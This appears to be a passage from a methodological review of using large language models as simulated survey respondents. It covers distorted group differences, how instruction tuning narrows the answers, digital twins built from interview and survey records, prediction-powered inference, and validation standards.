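The shrinkage was very uneven. Differences between income groups kept 71% of their size. Differences between religious groups kept 63% on questions about people's circumstances, such as debts and savings, but typically vanished on questions about attitudes. Differences by ethnic origin nearly vanished.

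Some differences even reversed in the simulations. Roman Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government is not responsible for ensuring an adequate income in retirement, but in simulations by seven of the eleven models, atheists were more likely to say this.

Other studies found that models barely responded to identity. In *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), replacing the entire demographic identity in the prompt changed a model's answers by less than 2% of their error, and race had the least influence. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) reports that on half of the questions tested, models expressed the same viewpoint regardless of the profile.

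### Group differences that grow

Simulations most often exaggerate the influence of political party. In *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, an early draft, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) had about 30 models answer 30 policy questions as if they were participants in the 2021 Cooperative Election Study, a large US survey. They fitted regressions to the real and simulated answers to compare how much each trait mattered. The models relied heavily on party on every issue, with much less sign that they used other traits accurately. The researchers attribute this to stereotypes of what each party's supporters believe.

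GPT-3.5 Turbo's estimate of support for a policy was off by an average of 10 points for the whole sample, 18 for Democrats and 30 for Republicans. The overall error was smaller because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. This pattern could arise whether the simulated parties were too far apart or too close together. The evidence that they were too far apart comes from the regressions.

Every model was less accurate for Republicans than for Democrats. Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, described the same weakness in a 2026 summary of its own and others' tests.

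Shor and colleagues also conclude that accuracy falls sharply for rare combinations such as Black Republicans, but their figures for GPT-3.5 Turbo are mixed. The average error was 27 points for Black Republicans, slightly less than for Republicans as a whole, but the simulated majority matched the real one on only half of the issues, compared with 80% for all Republicans.

In their test of prompt order, shuffling the facts in 200 personas without changing them moved GPT-3.5 Turbo's estimates of public support by 6 to 20 points, depending on the issue. This strengthens the suspicion that prompt order accounts for some of the weight on values in Suchecki and Florès's results.

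Chen and colleagues measured the gap between the highest and lowest groups on each question in the US General Social Survey and the World Values Survey, which covers dozens of countries. The typical simulated gap was 1.3 to 4.1 times the real one in the US survey and 2.0 to 4.7 times in the World Values Survey, depending on the model. The US personas included party and political views, but the international ones included neither, so party cannot fully explain the exaggeration.

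Sampling noise may account for part of this. The real gaps were calculated from the full surveys, but the simulated gaps came from only about 100 respondents per question, and small groups tend to produce wide gaps by chance. But noise cannot explain the most extreme cases. Political views account for about 1.5% of the real variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but for up to 67% in the simulations. With seven political groups and 100 respondents, answers unrelated to political views would give about 6% by chance.

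### What decides the direction

The two studies that measured group differences most directly reached opposite conclusions.

| | Wang, Shan and Ku | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Typical simulated gap, relative to the real one | About 0.2 times | 1.3 to 4.7 times |
| Party in the persona | No | Only in the US survey |
| Form of the answers | A probability for every option | One answer per respondent in the main results |
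| Real gaps included | At least 5 points | Any size |

Model choice alone is unlikely to explain the conflict. Both studies included Llama 3.1 8B and a larger Llama model, and Chen's team found inflated gaps in every model they tested.

Naming a trait in the prompt clearly affects the simulated answers. Wang, Shan and Ku tested this by giving each simulated respondent the profile of another person, chosen at random, while keeping the respondent's own earlier answers. In reality, people with household incomes of at least $100,000 are 45 percentage points more likely than those earning $30,000 to $50,000 to own investments outside a retirement account. In the median model, this gap was 51 points when the team grouped simulated respondents by the income in the prompt, but 2 points when they grouped the same answers by the respondents' real incomes.

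Removing traits had a similar effect. When the team dropped religion and a few other facts from the profile, the median model reproduced 13% of religious differences, down from 23%. Even with religion and race in the prompt, the models missed most of the differences in attitudes.

Naming a trait can also shift the answer for the whole population. When Li and colleagues added religion to personas that already gave sex, race and education, GPT-4's dominant answer on abortion changed from always allowing it to allowing it only after rape or incest, or when the woman's life is in danger. About half of the real respondents chose the more permissive answer. In a real survey, the subgroups add up to the same total however finely a researcher divides them. Li's team calls this property structural consistency, and the simulations lacked it.

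A second explanation is that models exaggerate group differences when public discussion ties the trait to the topic, and understate them when it does not. This would fit the exaggerated differences between parties, and perhaps the missing differences between religious groups on economic policy. None of these studies tested it directly. The closest evidence is an exploratory comparison by Wang, Shan and Ku, in which the median model reproduced 76% of group differences in circumstances but only 22% of those in attitudes.

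That result has another possible explanation, since income and age determine much of what people own and owe. The statistical model also did better on circumstances, though its scores of 92% and 77% were much closer together. A proper test would count how often ordinary text connects each trait with each topic, then check whether those counts predict the simulated gaps on questions where the real gaps are equally large.

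The way a model's probabilities are turned into answers could matter too. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 60% for one group and 40% for another. The gap is 20 points if a researcher uses the probabilities, but 100 points if the software always picks the likelier answer. This difference probably explains little of the conflict, because Chen's team sampled answers at a temperature of 1, which should preserve a 20-point gap on average.

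The choice of comparisons probably explains more. Chen's team included cases where real groups hardly differ, and in those cases almost any simulated gap counts as inflation. Wang, Shan and Ku left them out and selected only large real gaps, which makes shrinkage easier to find. But the statistical model was tested on the same selected gaps and preserved far more of the differences, so the selection alone does not explain the shrinkage.

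A single simulation of AI companion users could exaggerate some group differences and miss others. If public discussion associates companions with lonely young men, for instance, the simulation might overstate how differently those men respond, while showing no difference between religious or ethnic groups whose experiences do differ.

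## What instruction tuning does to the range of answers

Developers first train a base model, which only predicts text, and then tune it to follow instructions. Tuning usually has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from sample requests paired with good answers. In preference training, best known in the form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people or another model compare answers to the same request, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. The usual training objectives suggest that tuning narrows the range of simulated answers more than training on text prediction does, and researchers can test this by comparing base models with their tuned versions.

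### Early signs

In *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024) ran 14 psychology studies on GPT-3.5 in place of people. They could not analyze six of the studies because, across repeated runs, the model always or almost always gave the same answer to questions about politics, economic preferences and morality that divide real people. They had no base version of the model for comparison, so they could not determine the cause.

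*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk et al., 2024) found that models trained with RLHF handled unfamiliar requests better than models with only supervised fine-tuning, but produced much less varied outputs. The tasks were summarizing texts and following instructions, so this is evidence about writing rather than opinions. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the method, describes a similar effect, in which RLHF shifts probability toward answers that were already likely.

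### How SimBench scores a model

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) made the comparison on human data. Its 20 datasets include participants from more than 130 countries. Some questions ask for opinions or self-descriptions, while others ask people to choose between two gambles, resolve a moral dilemma, rate a joke or answer a quiz question. The model receives a short description of a group, such as US workers on Amazon's crowdwork site, and estimates the share of the group that chose each option. In 7,167 test cases the group is everyone in the dataset, and in another 6,343 it is a narrower group, such as people aged 30 to 49.

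The score uses the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the real and predicted shares:

TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|.

It is 0 for a perfect match and 1 if the two distributions have no answer in common. If P is the human distribution, Q the model's and U an even split over all options, then

S = 100 × (1 − TVD(P, Q) / average TVD(P, U)),

where the average covers all questions in the same dataset. A perfect model scores 100, and one that always splits its guess evenly averages 0.

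Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had the highest score of the 45 models, 40.80. Ten models scored below zero. The best base model, OLMo-2 32B, scored 15.90, and the base version of Llama 3.1 70B scored 1.21, hardly better than an even split. Base models are therefore inaccurate simulators even without tuning, whatever tuning does to the range of answers. Larger models generally scored higher, so current ones may do better.

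Claude's score was 67 on questions from US opinion surveys, 5.5 on gambles, −9 on a test of Machiavellianism and −38 on the larger of two sets of moral dilemmas. Hu and colleagues suspect that tuning discourages models from predicting answers that endorse manipulation, which may explain the Machiavellianism score but does not explain the poor results on gambles and moral dilemmas. The five best models also scored 1 to 5 points lower on questions about a specific group than on questions about the whole population. On questions chosen because the groups differ, the loss was largest for groups defined by how religious they are (10 points) and smallest for groups defined by gender (1 point).

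### Agreement and disagreement

Entropy measures how evenly answers are spread over the options:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

Dividing H by the logarithm of the number of options gives normalized entropy, which is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 1 if every option is equally popular. Entropy ignores the order of the options, so it can't replace variance. Answers split evenly between 1 and 5 have the same entropy as answers split evenly between 3 and 4, but four times the SD.

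Suppose a dataset consists of two questions with four options each. On one, nearly everyone agrees, and on the other, people are divided.

| | Near consensus | Divided |
|---|---|---|
| People's answers | 85, 5, 5, 5% | 30, 30, 20, 20% |
| Normalized entropy | 0.42 | 0.99 |
| Score of a confident guess (70, 10, 10, 10%) | 57 | −14 |
| Score of a vague guess (40, 20, 20, 20%) | −29 | 71 |
| Score of an even split (25% each) | −71 | 71 |

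The confident and the vague guess have the same average score, 21, but fail on opposite kinds of questions. Hu and colleagues found a similar contrast between tuned and base models when they compared 13 base models with their tuned versions on questions sorted by the entropy of the human answers. Tuning raised the score by as much as 40 points on questions where people nearly all agreed. The gain shrank as disagreement grew, disappeared at a normalized entropy of about 0.8, and became a loss above that.

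The correlation between human entropy and the gain from tuning was −0.94, but that figure comes from averages over groups of questions. The models' errors on individual questions are much less predictable. A regression that included the dataset, the model and human entropy explained only 17% of the variation in those errors.

The question of whether ten years with an AI companion did someone good probably divides people, and tuning does the most harm on divided questions. A base model would not necessarily forecast the answers well, though. In the example, an even split scores 71 on the divided question without using any information about people. Many base models scored close to an even split overall, so some of their advantage on divided questions may come from vague guesses. The results are better evidence that tuned models are overconfident on such questions than that base models capture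 how people divide.

### Two effects in opposite directions

Instruction tuning raised the score by 4.72 points on average. Qwen2.5 72B rose from 13.34 to 27.61, while OLMo-2 7B fell from 2.56 to −21.36. Hu and colleagues used a mediation analysis to split the average gain into two parts. They estimated that tuning lowers the normalized entropy of a model's predictions by 0.11 and that, with tuning held constant, each full unit of entropy adds 15.60 points to the score. Multiplying these estimates gives a loss of 1.74 points from narrower predictions. The rest of tuning's effect is a gain of 6.46 points, which they attribute mainly to better instruction following.

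This comparison changes both the tuning and the way the researchers obtained predictions. They read a base model's prediction from the probabilities it gave to the answer letters, but they asked tuned models to state percentages. When they used letter probabilities for tuned models too, the scores were far lower, often well below zero. Some of the 6.46 points may therefore come from asking for percentages. The loss of 1.74 points reflects how narrow those stated percentages are. A researcher who collects one answer per simulated person relies instead on the letter probabilities, where the loss is probably larger.

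The split also assumes that wider predictions help equally on every question, although the main finding is that they help on divided questions and hurt on questions with near consensus. The split is causal only if nothing else, such as a model's general competence, affects both its entropy and its score.

No single stage of tuning accounts for the lower scores. The 32B version of OLMo-2 scored 15.90 as a base model, 11.28 after supervised fine-tuning, and 19.80 after preference training. The 7B version's score fell at both stages, from 2.56 to −11.36 and then to −19.62.

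### Variety without different people

SimBench compares whole distributions, so it cannot show whether simulated individuals differ from one another in any lasting way. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) tested this on ten open models with 7 billion parameters each. In one task, 150 simulated people twice named the color they associated with each of 199 words, such as "chalk" and "obligation". A real person's two answers for a word are usually closer to each other than to other people's answers. The study's measure of diversity is based on the gap between the variation across people and the variation within one person's answers. This measure was 15.82 for humans and much lower for every model.

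The other task asked which of two things is more similar to a third, for instance whether a whale or a penguin is more like a finch. A clustering model then estimated the probability that a population holds more than one version of a concept. Among humans, this was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Most models were well below both figures, and they generally showed no more variety on politicians than on animals. Two simulated people still agreed no more often than two real people, who agree about half the time, but the differences between simulated answers did not form distinct points of view.

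Putting unrelated or scrambled Wikipedia sentences before the question increased the diversity of answers more than personas did, which also suggests that more varied answers are not necessarily closer to human answers.

Preference training reduced diversity further, by about 0.5 points on the color measure and 0.08 on the probability of multiple concepts. Some Gemma models were exceptions, and both effects are small compared with the gap between the models and humans. The study also provides little evidence about base models. Nearly all the models without preference training had already been instruction-tuned, and the one true base model, Llama 2, gave so many unusable answers that Murthy and colleagues left it out of the results for both tasks. They therefore measured the effect of one further stage of tuning on models that were already too uniform.

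### Asking for the whole distribution

One response is to ask the model how a group's answers are distributed instead of sampling individuals. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compared three ways of getting a distribution from a tuned model: reading the probabilities of the answer letters, requesting a string of 30 sample answers, and requesting percentages. The questions covered political and social attitudes in the United States and other countries, and interest in 235 books.

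The first test used a biased coin. Even when the prompt stated the chance of heads, the probabilities the models assigned to "H" and "T" did not match it. The models came much closer when they gave percentages or wrote out strings of 30 flips.

The survey results followed the same order. The table gives the average total variation distance from the real answers, so lower is better. An even split scores 0.363.

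| Model | Percentages | 30 sample answers | Letter probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |

Asking GPT-4 for percentages cut its error by more than half, much as Jang, Kim and Lee found with GPT-4o. Judged by the probabilities they gave each answer letter, all three models did worse than an even split across the options, largely because they put nearly all the probability on one or two of them.

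These figures measure distance from the human answers, not spread, so they do not measure how much of the missing variance came back. The descriptions also contain stereotypes. When the models were given only a party label, their answers implied that 13% of Democrats would be "very unlikely" to read a typical book on the list, compared with 33% of the real Democrats. Showing the models real answers to five similar questions reduced this error. On two of the three datasets, Meister and colleagues also asked people to guess how groups had answered. GPT-4's average error was 0.204, compared with 0.250 for the people. This is a modest achievement, since people are known to be poor at guessing what their political opponents think.

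Percentages don't show which answers came from the same person. A researcher can draw simulated people from them, but Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that drawing each answer separately weakens the links between one person's answers.

### Retraining and unlearning

The alternative is to change the model itself. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions of Public Opinions*, Suh and colleagues (2025) trained models to match the share of each US subgroup that chose each answer to thousands of survey questions. This reduced the distance from human answers by up to 46% compared with other methods, and the improvement carried over to surveys outside the training data. Like Meister's team, they measured this distance rather than how much variance the models recovered.

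SimBench also reports results for Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained on the choices people made in psychology experiments. Centaur scored 8.54, compared with 1.21 for the base model and 16.56 for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. Unlike the instruction-tuned version, it did better on questions where people disagree more. So further training does not have to narrow a model's predictions if the training data consist of varied human choices.

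Methods that improve predictions can also reduce their spread. *HouseholdBench* (2026) tests how well models predict households' economic outcomes and beliefs. Small fine-tuned models beat leading general models on its numerical questions when the researchers combined 16 predictions into one, but combining predictions removes variation that a simulated population would need.

Dalloul and Pfeifer (2026) report the clearest gain in spread itself in *Can LLMs Mimic Household Surveys?*, which one of them summarized in *Can LLMs Replace Survey Respondents?* (Towards Data Science, 2026). They asked simulated Americans how much inflation they expected. In real surveys, between 44% and 70% of respondents gave an answer more than three percentage points from the most common one. In simulations with five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, almost no simulated respondents did.

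Dalloul and Pfeifer suspect that the models had memorized official inflation figures and published survey averages, and repeated them regardless of persona. Memorization would be a cause of compression separate from instruction tuning, though they did not test a base model. Memorization cannot explain every failure. *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used unpublished data from a 2010 experiment on buying instant noodles in South Korea, which models are unlikely to have seen. Models that matched the average number of packs bought could still get the distribution badly wrong.

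To test their explanation, Dalloul and Pfeifer made the tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B unlearn the official figures. One method, gradient ascent, makes the model worse at predicting those figures, while further training on other material preserves its general abilities. The other, negative preference optimization, trains the model to avoid giving the figures as answers. Before unlearning, 92% of the simulated answers were identical to the most common one, and none were more than three points away. Afterward, 43% were more than three points away with either method, close to the 44% in the real survey.

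The two unlearning methods gave different results in a second test, which repeated a real experiment on how people revise their expectations after reading economic news. The model trained with negative preference optimization again gave nearly uniform answers, and the news had no effect on them. The model trained with gradient ascent gave answers that varied about as much as the human ones, and most of its simulated people revised their expectations in the same direction as real people after reading about monetary policy. But it assigned the highest inflation expectations to college graduates, contrary to the human pattern.

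## Digital twins and correction with human answers

Researchers can use human data to improve a simulation in two ways. They can add more information about each person to the prompt, hoping the model will then tell similar people apart, or they can ask some real people the question under study and use their answers to correct the simulated result. Adding information has restored part of the missing variation, most clearly when the information resembles the question. Correcting with real answers works well for averages but does very little to improve the simulated answers for individuals.

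### Interviews with a thousand Americans

*LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports the most favorable result so far. The study tested digital twins, which are simulated respondents that each draw on many recorded answers from one real person. An AI interviewer spent about two hours with each of 1,052 Americans, discussing their life stories and views on current issues. The participants also completed the General Social Survey and a personality questionnaire, played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

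GPT-4o then answered the survey as each person. Its prompt contained the interview transcript, the person's answers to other survey questions, or both. The team left out the answer the twin had to predict and dropped 27 survey questions that nearly repeated something in the interview.

People gave the same answer as two weeks earlier 79.5% of the time, so the study scores the twins relative to that figure. Twins given both sources reached 86% of people's own consistency, and twins given only the interview reached 83%. Twins given only age, gender, race and political ideology already reached 74%, so a score of 86% doesn't mean that a twin is close to a copy of the person.

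A 2026 revision repeated the simulations with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Twins with both sources now matched the person's answer about 73% of the time, which is 92% of the rate at which people repeated their own answers. The revision also compares the spread of the answers and the links between them.

| | Demographics only | Interview and survey | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
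| Average correlation between two questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Average correlation of attitudes with ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Size of experimental effects relative to people's (median) | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |

The same model produced both simulated columns, so the improvement comes from the information about people. That information closed more than half of the gap in SD and about 60% of the gap in both correlations. Accuracy also rose, so the added variety roughly matched real differences between people. In a check on 200 participants, twins with only demographics matched their person 61% of the time, compared with 73% for twins with both sources. Star signs and scrambled text can also widen the spread of simulated answers, but nobody has shown that they make the answers more accurate.

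Some of this success depends on overlap between the prompt and the questions. The interviews contain the answer to about one in ten of the scored survey questions, and a basis for inferring it for about four in ten. In the economic games, where a life story helps less, twins with both sources missed people's choices by 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly more than the 0.28 error from predicting the average choice for everyone. Predicting a person's verdict on ten years with an AI companion may be more like predicting the game choices than the survey answers, since little in the person's past bears on it directly.

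After collecting the data, three of the authors founded a company that develops simulations of human behavior. In the revision, Park and colleagues acknowledge that none of the distortions disappeared, and they warn that twins can predict individuals well and still compress the variance of the sample.

### Nineteen new studies

Twin-2K-500 is a public dataset of 2,058 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions about their demographics, personality, cognitive abilities and economic preferences. Digital twins built from these records were 72% accurate on questions held back from the prompt, compared with 82% for people answering the same questions a second time.

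Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*. They invited the same people back for 19 new studies and ran each study on their twins as well. The topics included sharing news, buying luxury goods, privacy and hiring by algorithm, and the team preregistered 164 outcomes. To create each twin, they gave GPT-4.1 about 128,000 characters of the person's earlier answers. The later version of the paper is titled *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*.

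The twins' answers had a smaller SD than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. *Item-Mean Surrogates* reanalyzed 133 of the questions and found that the twins' SD was typically 0.63 times the people's, which leaves about 40% of the variance. The correlation between the twins' answers and those of the people they simulated averaged 0.197.

The twins' averages were also off, by 0.35 of a human SD on a typical outcome. Peng and colleagues note that surveying about ten real people would give a similarly good estimate. Some of the errors were systematic. The twins were more accepting of algorithmic hiring than their human counterparts, found targeted advertising less intrusive and reported using Netflix and TikTok less. A bias toward seeing technology as safe is a concern for anyone simulating users of an AI product.

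Richer records improved some measures but not others. The accuracy figures in the table come from the original study and cover nearly all of its outcomes. The last column comes from the reanalysis, which used the same model at temperature zero. It gives the share of individual differences from the average answer that the twins explained.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Individual differences explained |
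|---|---|---|
| None | 73.4% | 0.1% |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 2.2% |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 74.8% | 4.4% |

The full records doubled how much the twins explained about individuals, though the amount was still small, and widened the spread of the answers. They barely changed accuracy and did not improve the estimates of population averages. Random answers would have scored 62.9% on accuracy, so a twin can appear fairly accurate without any information about the person it simulates.

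### How a twin can be accurate and uninformative

Accuracy here means 100% minus the average gap between the twin's answer and the person's, as a percentage of the scale's range. A scale from 1 to 7 has a range of six points. If people's answers typically differ from the average by one point, a program that gives everyone the average answer will be off by one-sixth of the range and score 83%, even though it predicts no differences between people.

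*Item-Mean Surrogates* applied this rule. On the 133 questions it reanalyzed from Peng's studies, the rule scored 76.9% and the best version of the twins scored 75.8%. The rule also outscored the simulated respondents in three other datasets, including the GPT-3 answers that Argyle's team had released, by as much as 2.9 points. The rule has an advantage because it uses other people's answers to the question, which the twins did not have. But a twin's score on this measure is not evidence that it represents a particular person, since such a rule can score higher.

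Correlation across people measures whether people who give higher answers than others have twins who do the same. It can improve without a gain in accuracy. Peng's team gives the example of two demographically similar people who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins that know only their demographics might both answer 3, while twins with full records might answer 3 and 5. Each twin is off by one point in both cases, but only the second pair is in the right order. On the actual survey question, full records raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 and accuracy only from 89.2% to 90.7%.

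How researchers compute the correlation matters just as much. Park's team reports a correlation of 0.86 for personality, but calculates it across each person's five traits, so a twin scores higher if it reproduces which traits people in general score higher on. Twins given only demographics reached 0.73 on this measure, even though their errors were as large as those from predicting the average score for everyone. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), which built twins from socio-economic survey data, reports accuracy, correlation and spread separately.

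Low correlation can also justify a narrow spread, because a perfect forecaster with weak information would make point forecasts near the average. Such a forecaster would show the same pattern that Peng's team treats as a failure, in which twins with full records gave answers closer to those of twins with no personal information (an average distance of 0.175 of the scale) than to those of their own humans (0.252).

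A better test compares the spread with the correlation. If forecasts are correct on average at every level, then

SD of forecasts / SD of real answers = correlation between them.

At temperature zero, the twins' average correlation was 0.23, so sound forecasts would have an SD about 0.23 times the human one. The actual ratio was 0.63, so when two twins differ by one point, their human counterparts differ on average by only about 0.23/0.63, or 0.37 of a point. This figure is rough because it uses averages over many questions. Still, like Suchecki and Florès's simulated Europeans, the twins varied less than a real population but more than good forecasts would.

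### What five hundred answers leave out

Some of the variation that the twins miss is noise. Twin-2K-500 can be used to estimate how much, because its participants answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart. On 49 such questions, *Item-Mean Surrogates* found that 61% of the variance in people's differences from the average answer was stable and 39% was noise. Twins running on GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller model, explained about 5% of this variance.

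The reanalysis also fitted a regression to the records behind the personas. Unlike the twins, the regression could learn from other participants' answers to each question. It explained 15%. Together, these figures divide the variance roughly as follows:

- 5% that the twins explained;
- 10% that a regression could find in the records but the twins missed;
- 46% that was stable but that neither method recovered;
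- 39% that was noise.

A better model might recover the 10%, but the 46% is harder to recover because the records may not contain the relevant facts. A more flexible statistical method might recover some of it, but Peng's team tried one on the 19 studies and got a similar result. Even after the method was trained on 650 people's answers to the same question, its predictions for other people had a correlation below 0.29 with their actual answers.

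Most of the stable variance is specific to the question. People's general tendency to give higher or lower answers than others accounts for 6 of the 61 percentage points. The other 55 come from stable reactions to particular questions, such as liking jazz more than most people do, and the twins recovered about a tenth of that part. The twins' answers explained 13.4% of the variance on ten questions about support for policies, but only 0.4% on 29 questions about other topics. The stable differences between people were about equally large in both sets.

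This partly reconciles the two sets of results. Park's twins predicted a person's attitudes from their other attitudes, while Peng's predicted reactions to new products, stories and situations. The models and scoring rules also differed, so relevance is probably not the whole explanation. A four-week retest also cannot show whether a twin stays accurate as the person changes. Researchers can test that better by following twins across waves of the pandemic.

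Fine-tuning has the same limit. Peng's team trained GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers and tested it on the 19 studies. The typical SD rose from 63% to 93% of the human value, but the answers became less informative about individual participants. Question-specific differences between people explained 1.7% of the variance, down from 4.3%. The average error in the question means also rose, from 8.6 to 20.3 points on a 100-point scale.

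Park's team had more success when it trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on its participants' answers. The tuned model came closer to the human spread and correlations than Claude did with the same information, but its training included the tasks that the team then scored. On the games, the tuned model gave nearly everyone the same answer. In another dataset, a model trained on 170 social science studies explained 7.6% of individual differences in those studies and 0.7% in 40 new ones. An untuned model explained 1.8% in the new studies.

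A person's earlier answer to the same question was the most useful information for predicting their answer. It recovered 58% of the stable question-specific differences, about six times as much as the twins recovered from hundreds of other answers. This is a reason for researchers with limited budgets to ask people the question.

### Correcting an average with real answers

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, combines many simulated answers with a smaller number of human ones. Let Ŷ be a simulated answer and Y the real answer of the same person. The corrected average is

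average of Ŷ over everyone + average of (Y − Ŷ) over the people who really answered.

Suppose a researcher simulates 1,000 real users of an AI companion, and the simulated users rate it 6.8 on average. The researcher then asks 100 of the real users, chosen at random, for their own ratings. These average 5.9, while the simulated ratings for the same 100 people average 6.9. The simulation is about one point too high, so the corrected average is 6.8 − 1.0 = 5.8. Because the 100 people are a random sample of those simulated, this corrects for the simulation's average error, however large it is.

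The method corrects an estimate but does not change the simulated people. For example, subtracting one point from each simulated person's answer would shift the average but leave the spread of answers unchanged.

A researcher can apply the formula to other quantities, such as the share of users who rate the companion at 3 or below, but compression then removes most of the benefit. If no simulated user gives such a low rating, both simulated terms are zero and the estimate is the share among the 100 real people, so the 1,000 simulated users add nothing. This would be likely for the minority of users whom researchers most need a forecast to identify.

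Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, tested PPI on three foreign-policy experiments with known human results. In one, people choose between a safe and a risky response to an epidemic, and the treatment is whether the text describes the outcomes as lives saved or lives lost. GPT-4o answered using personas drawn from the participants' survey records. The team then pretended to have only some of the human answers and measured how far the estimated treatment effects were from those in the full human sample.

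For people who decided alone, the typical error fell from 0.224 with no human answers to 0.112 with answers from 25% of the participants, 0.065 with 50% and 0.038 with 75%. The paper calls these effects "individual" to distinguish them from the decisions of groups, but they are averages over many people, so the improvement doesn't measure how well a given person's reaction can be predicted.

PPI halved the error of the uncorrected simulation, but a more useful comparison is with the same human answers on their own. Again with 25% of the participants, the mean error was 0.086 for the human answers alone and 0.100 for PPI, so the improvement came from the human answers, and adding the simulation made the estimate slightly worse.

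A tuned version of PPI avoids this by giving the simulation a weight λ:

average of Y + λ × (average of Ŷ over everyone − average of Ŷ over the people who really answered).

With λ = 0 the estimate uses only the human answers, and with λ = 1 it is the ordinary PPI estimate. The weight fitted to the data was only about 0.12, which gave an error of 0.085, compared with 0.086 for the human answers alone.

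Zhu and colleagues also tried human samples that overrepresented some group, such as conservatives or older people. A simulation of everyone might fill the gaps in such samples. Ordinary PPI reduced the error in 40.7% of 120,000 trials, but on average it increased the error for every experiment and sample size.

The team checked 108 combinations of an experiment and a personal characteristic to see whether the treatment affected some kinds of people more than others. The simulation and the human data agreed in 91 of them, or 84%, but this figure is misleadingly good because neither showed a significant difference in any of the 91. The simulation missed all six significant differences in the human data and showed eleven that the human data did not.

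The human benchmark is weak here. With 108 tests at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about five significant results, so the six human differences may not be real. The study therefore cannot show that the simulation missed true subgroup effects, but a researcher using only the simulation might have believed the eleven apparent effects it produced.

### Why weak signal limits the savings

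The small gain from tuned PPI follows from the low correlation between simulated and real answers. Suppose n people answer, their answers have variance σ², and the number of simulated answers is unlimited. The human average alone has a sampling variance of σ²/n. With the best possible weight, PPI lowers this to

(σ²/n) × (1 − r²),

where r is the correlation between people's answers and their twins'. The largest possible reduction is therefore r², however many simulated respondents a researcher creates.

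Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, measured this correlation in 12 behavioral studies reconstructed from Twin-2K-500. The highest value was 0.260, which caps the reduction in the number of people needed at just under 7%. A study that needed 1,000 people without the twins would need about 930 with them. It would need 960 at the average correlation from Peng's studies, about 0.2.

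A simulation can reproduce an experiment's average effect even when it barely predicts individual answers. The twins reproduced the framing effect, in which people choose differently when a text presents the same options as gains or as losses. Yet the correlation between the twins' answers and their humans' was 0.003, so the twins' answers held almost no information about individuals. Shuffling those answers among the people in each condition would remove even that information, but it would not change the average effect or the distribution.

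Twins can also be very useful in PPI when their averages are wrong. If twins rate everything two points too high but put people in the right order, they would do badly in a comparison of averages. A few human answers would be enough to correct the two-point error. Wang and colleagues conclude that resembling human results is neither necessary nor sufficient for replacing some human answers.

They also tried a more favorable case, a study of what Democrats and Republicans believe the other side thinks of them, where party membership is clearly relevant to the answers. Newer models and fuller descriptions improved some results but did not reliably reduce the number of people needed.

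The same reasoning explains why more spread can do harm. With ordinary PPI, where λ is 1, the sampling variance becomes

(σ²/n) × (1 + k² − 2rk),

where k is the simulated SD divided by the human SD. For Peng's twins, with k = 0.63 and r = 0.23, the result is 11% worse than using the human answers alone. If a researcher widened the twins' answers to the full human spread without improving the correlation, it would be 54% worse. The simulation helps only when k is less than twice r. Restoring variance is worth little for this purpose unless the added differences belong to the right people.

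### A standard for validation

Researchers often justify a simulation by showing that it reproduces some known human results, and then use it on related questions. Jessica Hullman calls this heuristic validation in *Validating language models as study participants* and argues that it cannot support conclusions about people. Her post summarizes a paper she wrote with David Broska, Huaman Sun and Aaron Shaw.

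They accept two routes to a valid estimate. The first is to substitute simulated answers directly for human ones, which requires showing that the study's questions did not leak into the model's training data and that the model's errors do not distort the quantity under study. Small average errors are not enough, because a model that is slightly more accurate for educated people, for example, can distort a comparison between education groups even when the overall average is nearly right. The second is statistical calibration, which uses methods such as PPI to correct the estimate with human answers.

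Peng's studies show how leakage can make a simulation look valid. In a famous finding, far more people become organ donors when donation is the default. The twins showed this effect strongly, but the people they were modeled on did not. In a less familiar test with green energy plans, the default influenced the people but not the twins. A researcher who checked the twins against the published organ donation result would have gained confidence in them for the wrong reason.

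The standard seems right for any claim about how many people an experience will harm or help. It is stricter than necessary for early exploration, and Hullman's group does not object to using simulations to generate ideas or test a questionnaire. The group also expects only modest gains from calibration. In the few published demonstrations with human participants, adding simulated answers helped at most as much as recruiting about 15% more people, even when the simulated sample was much larger than the human one.

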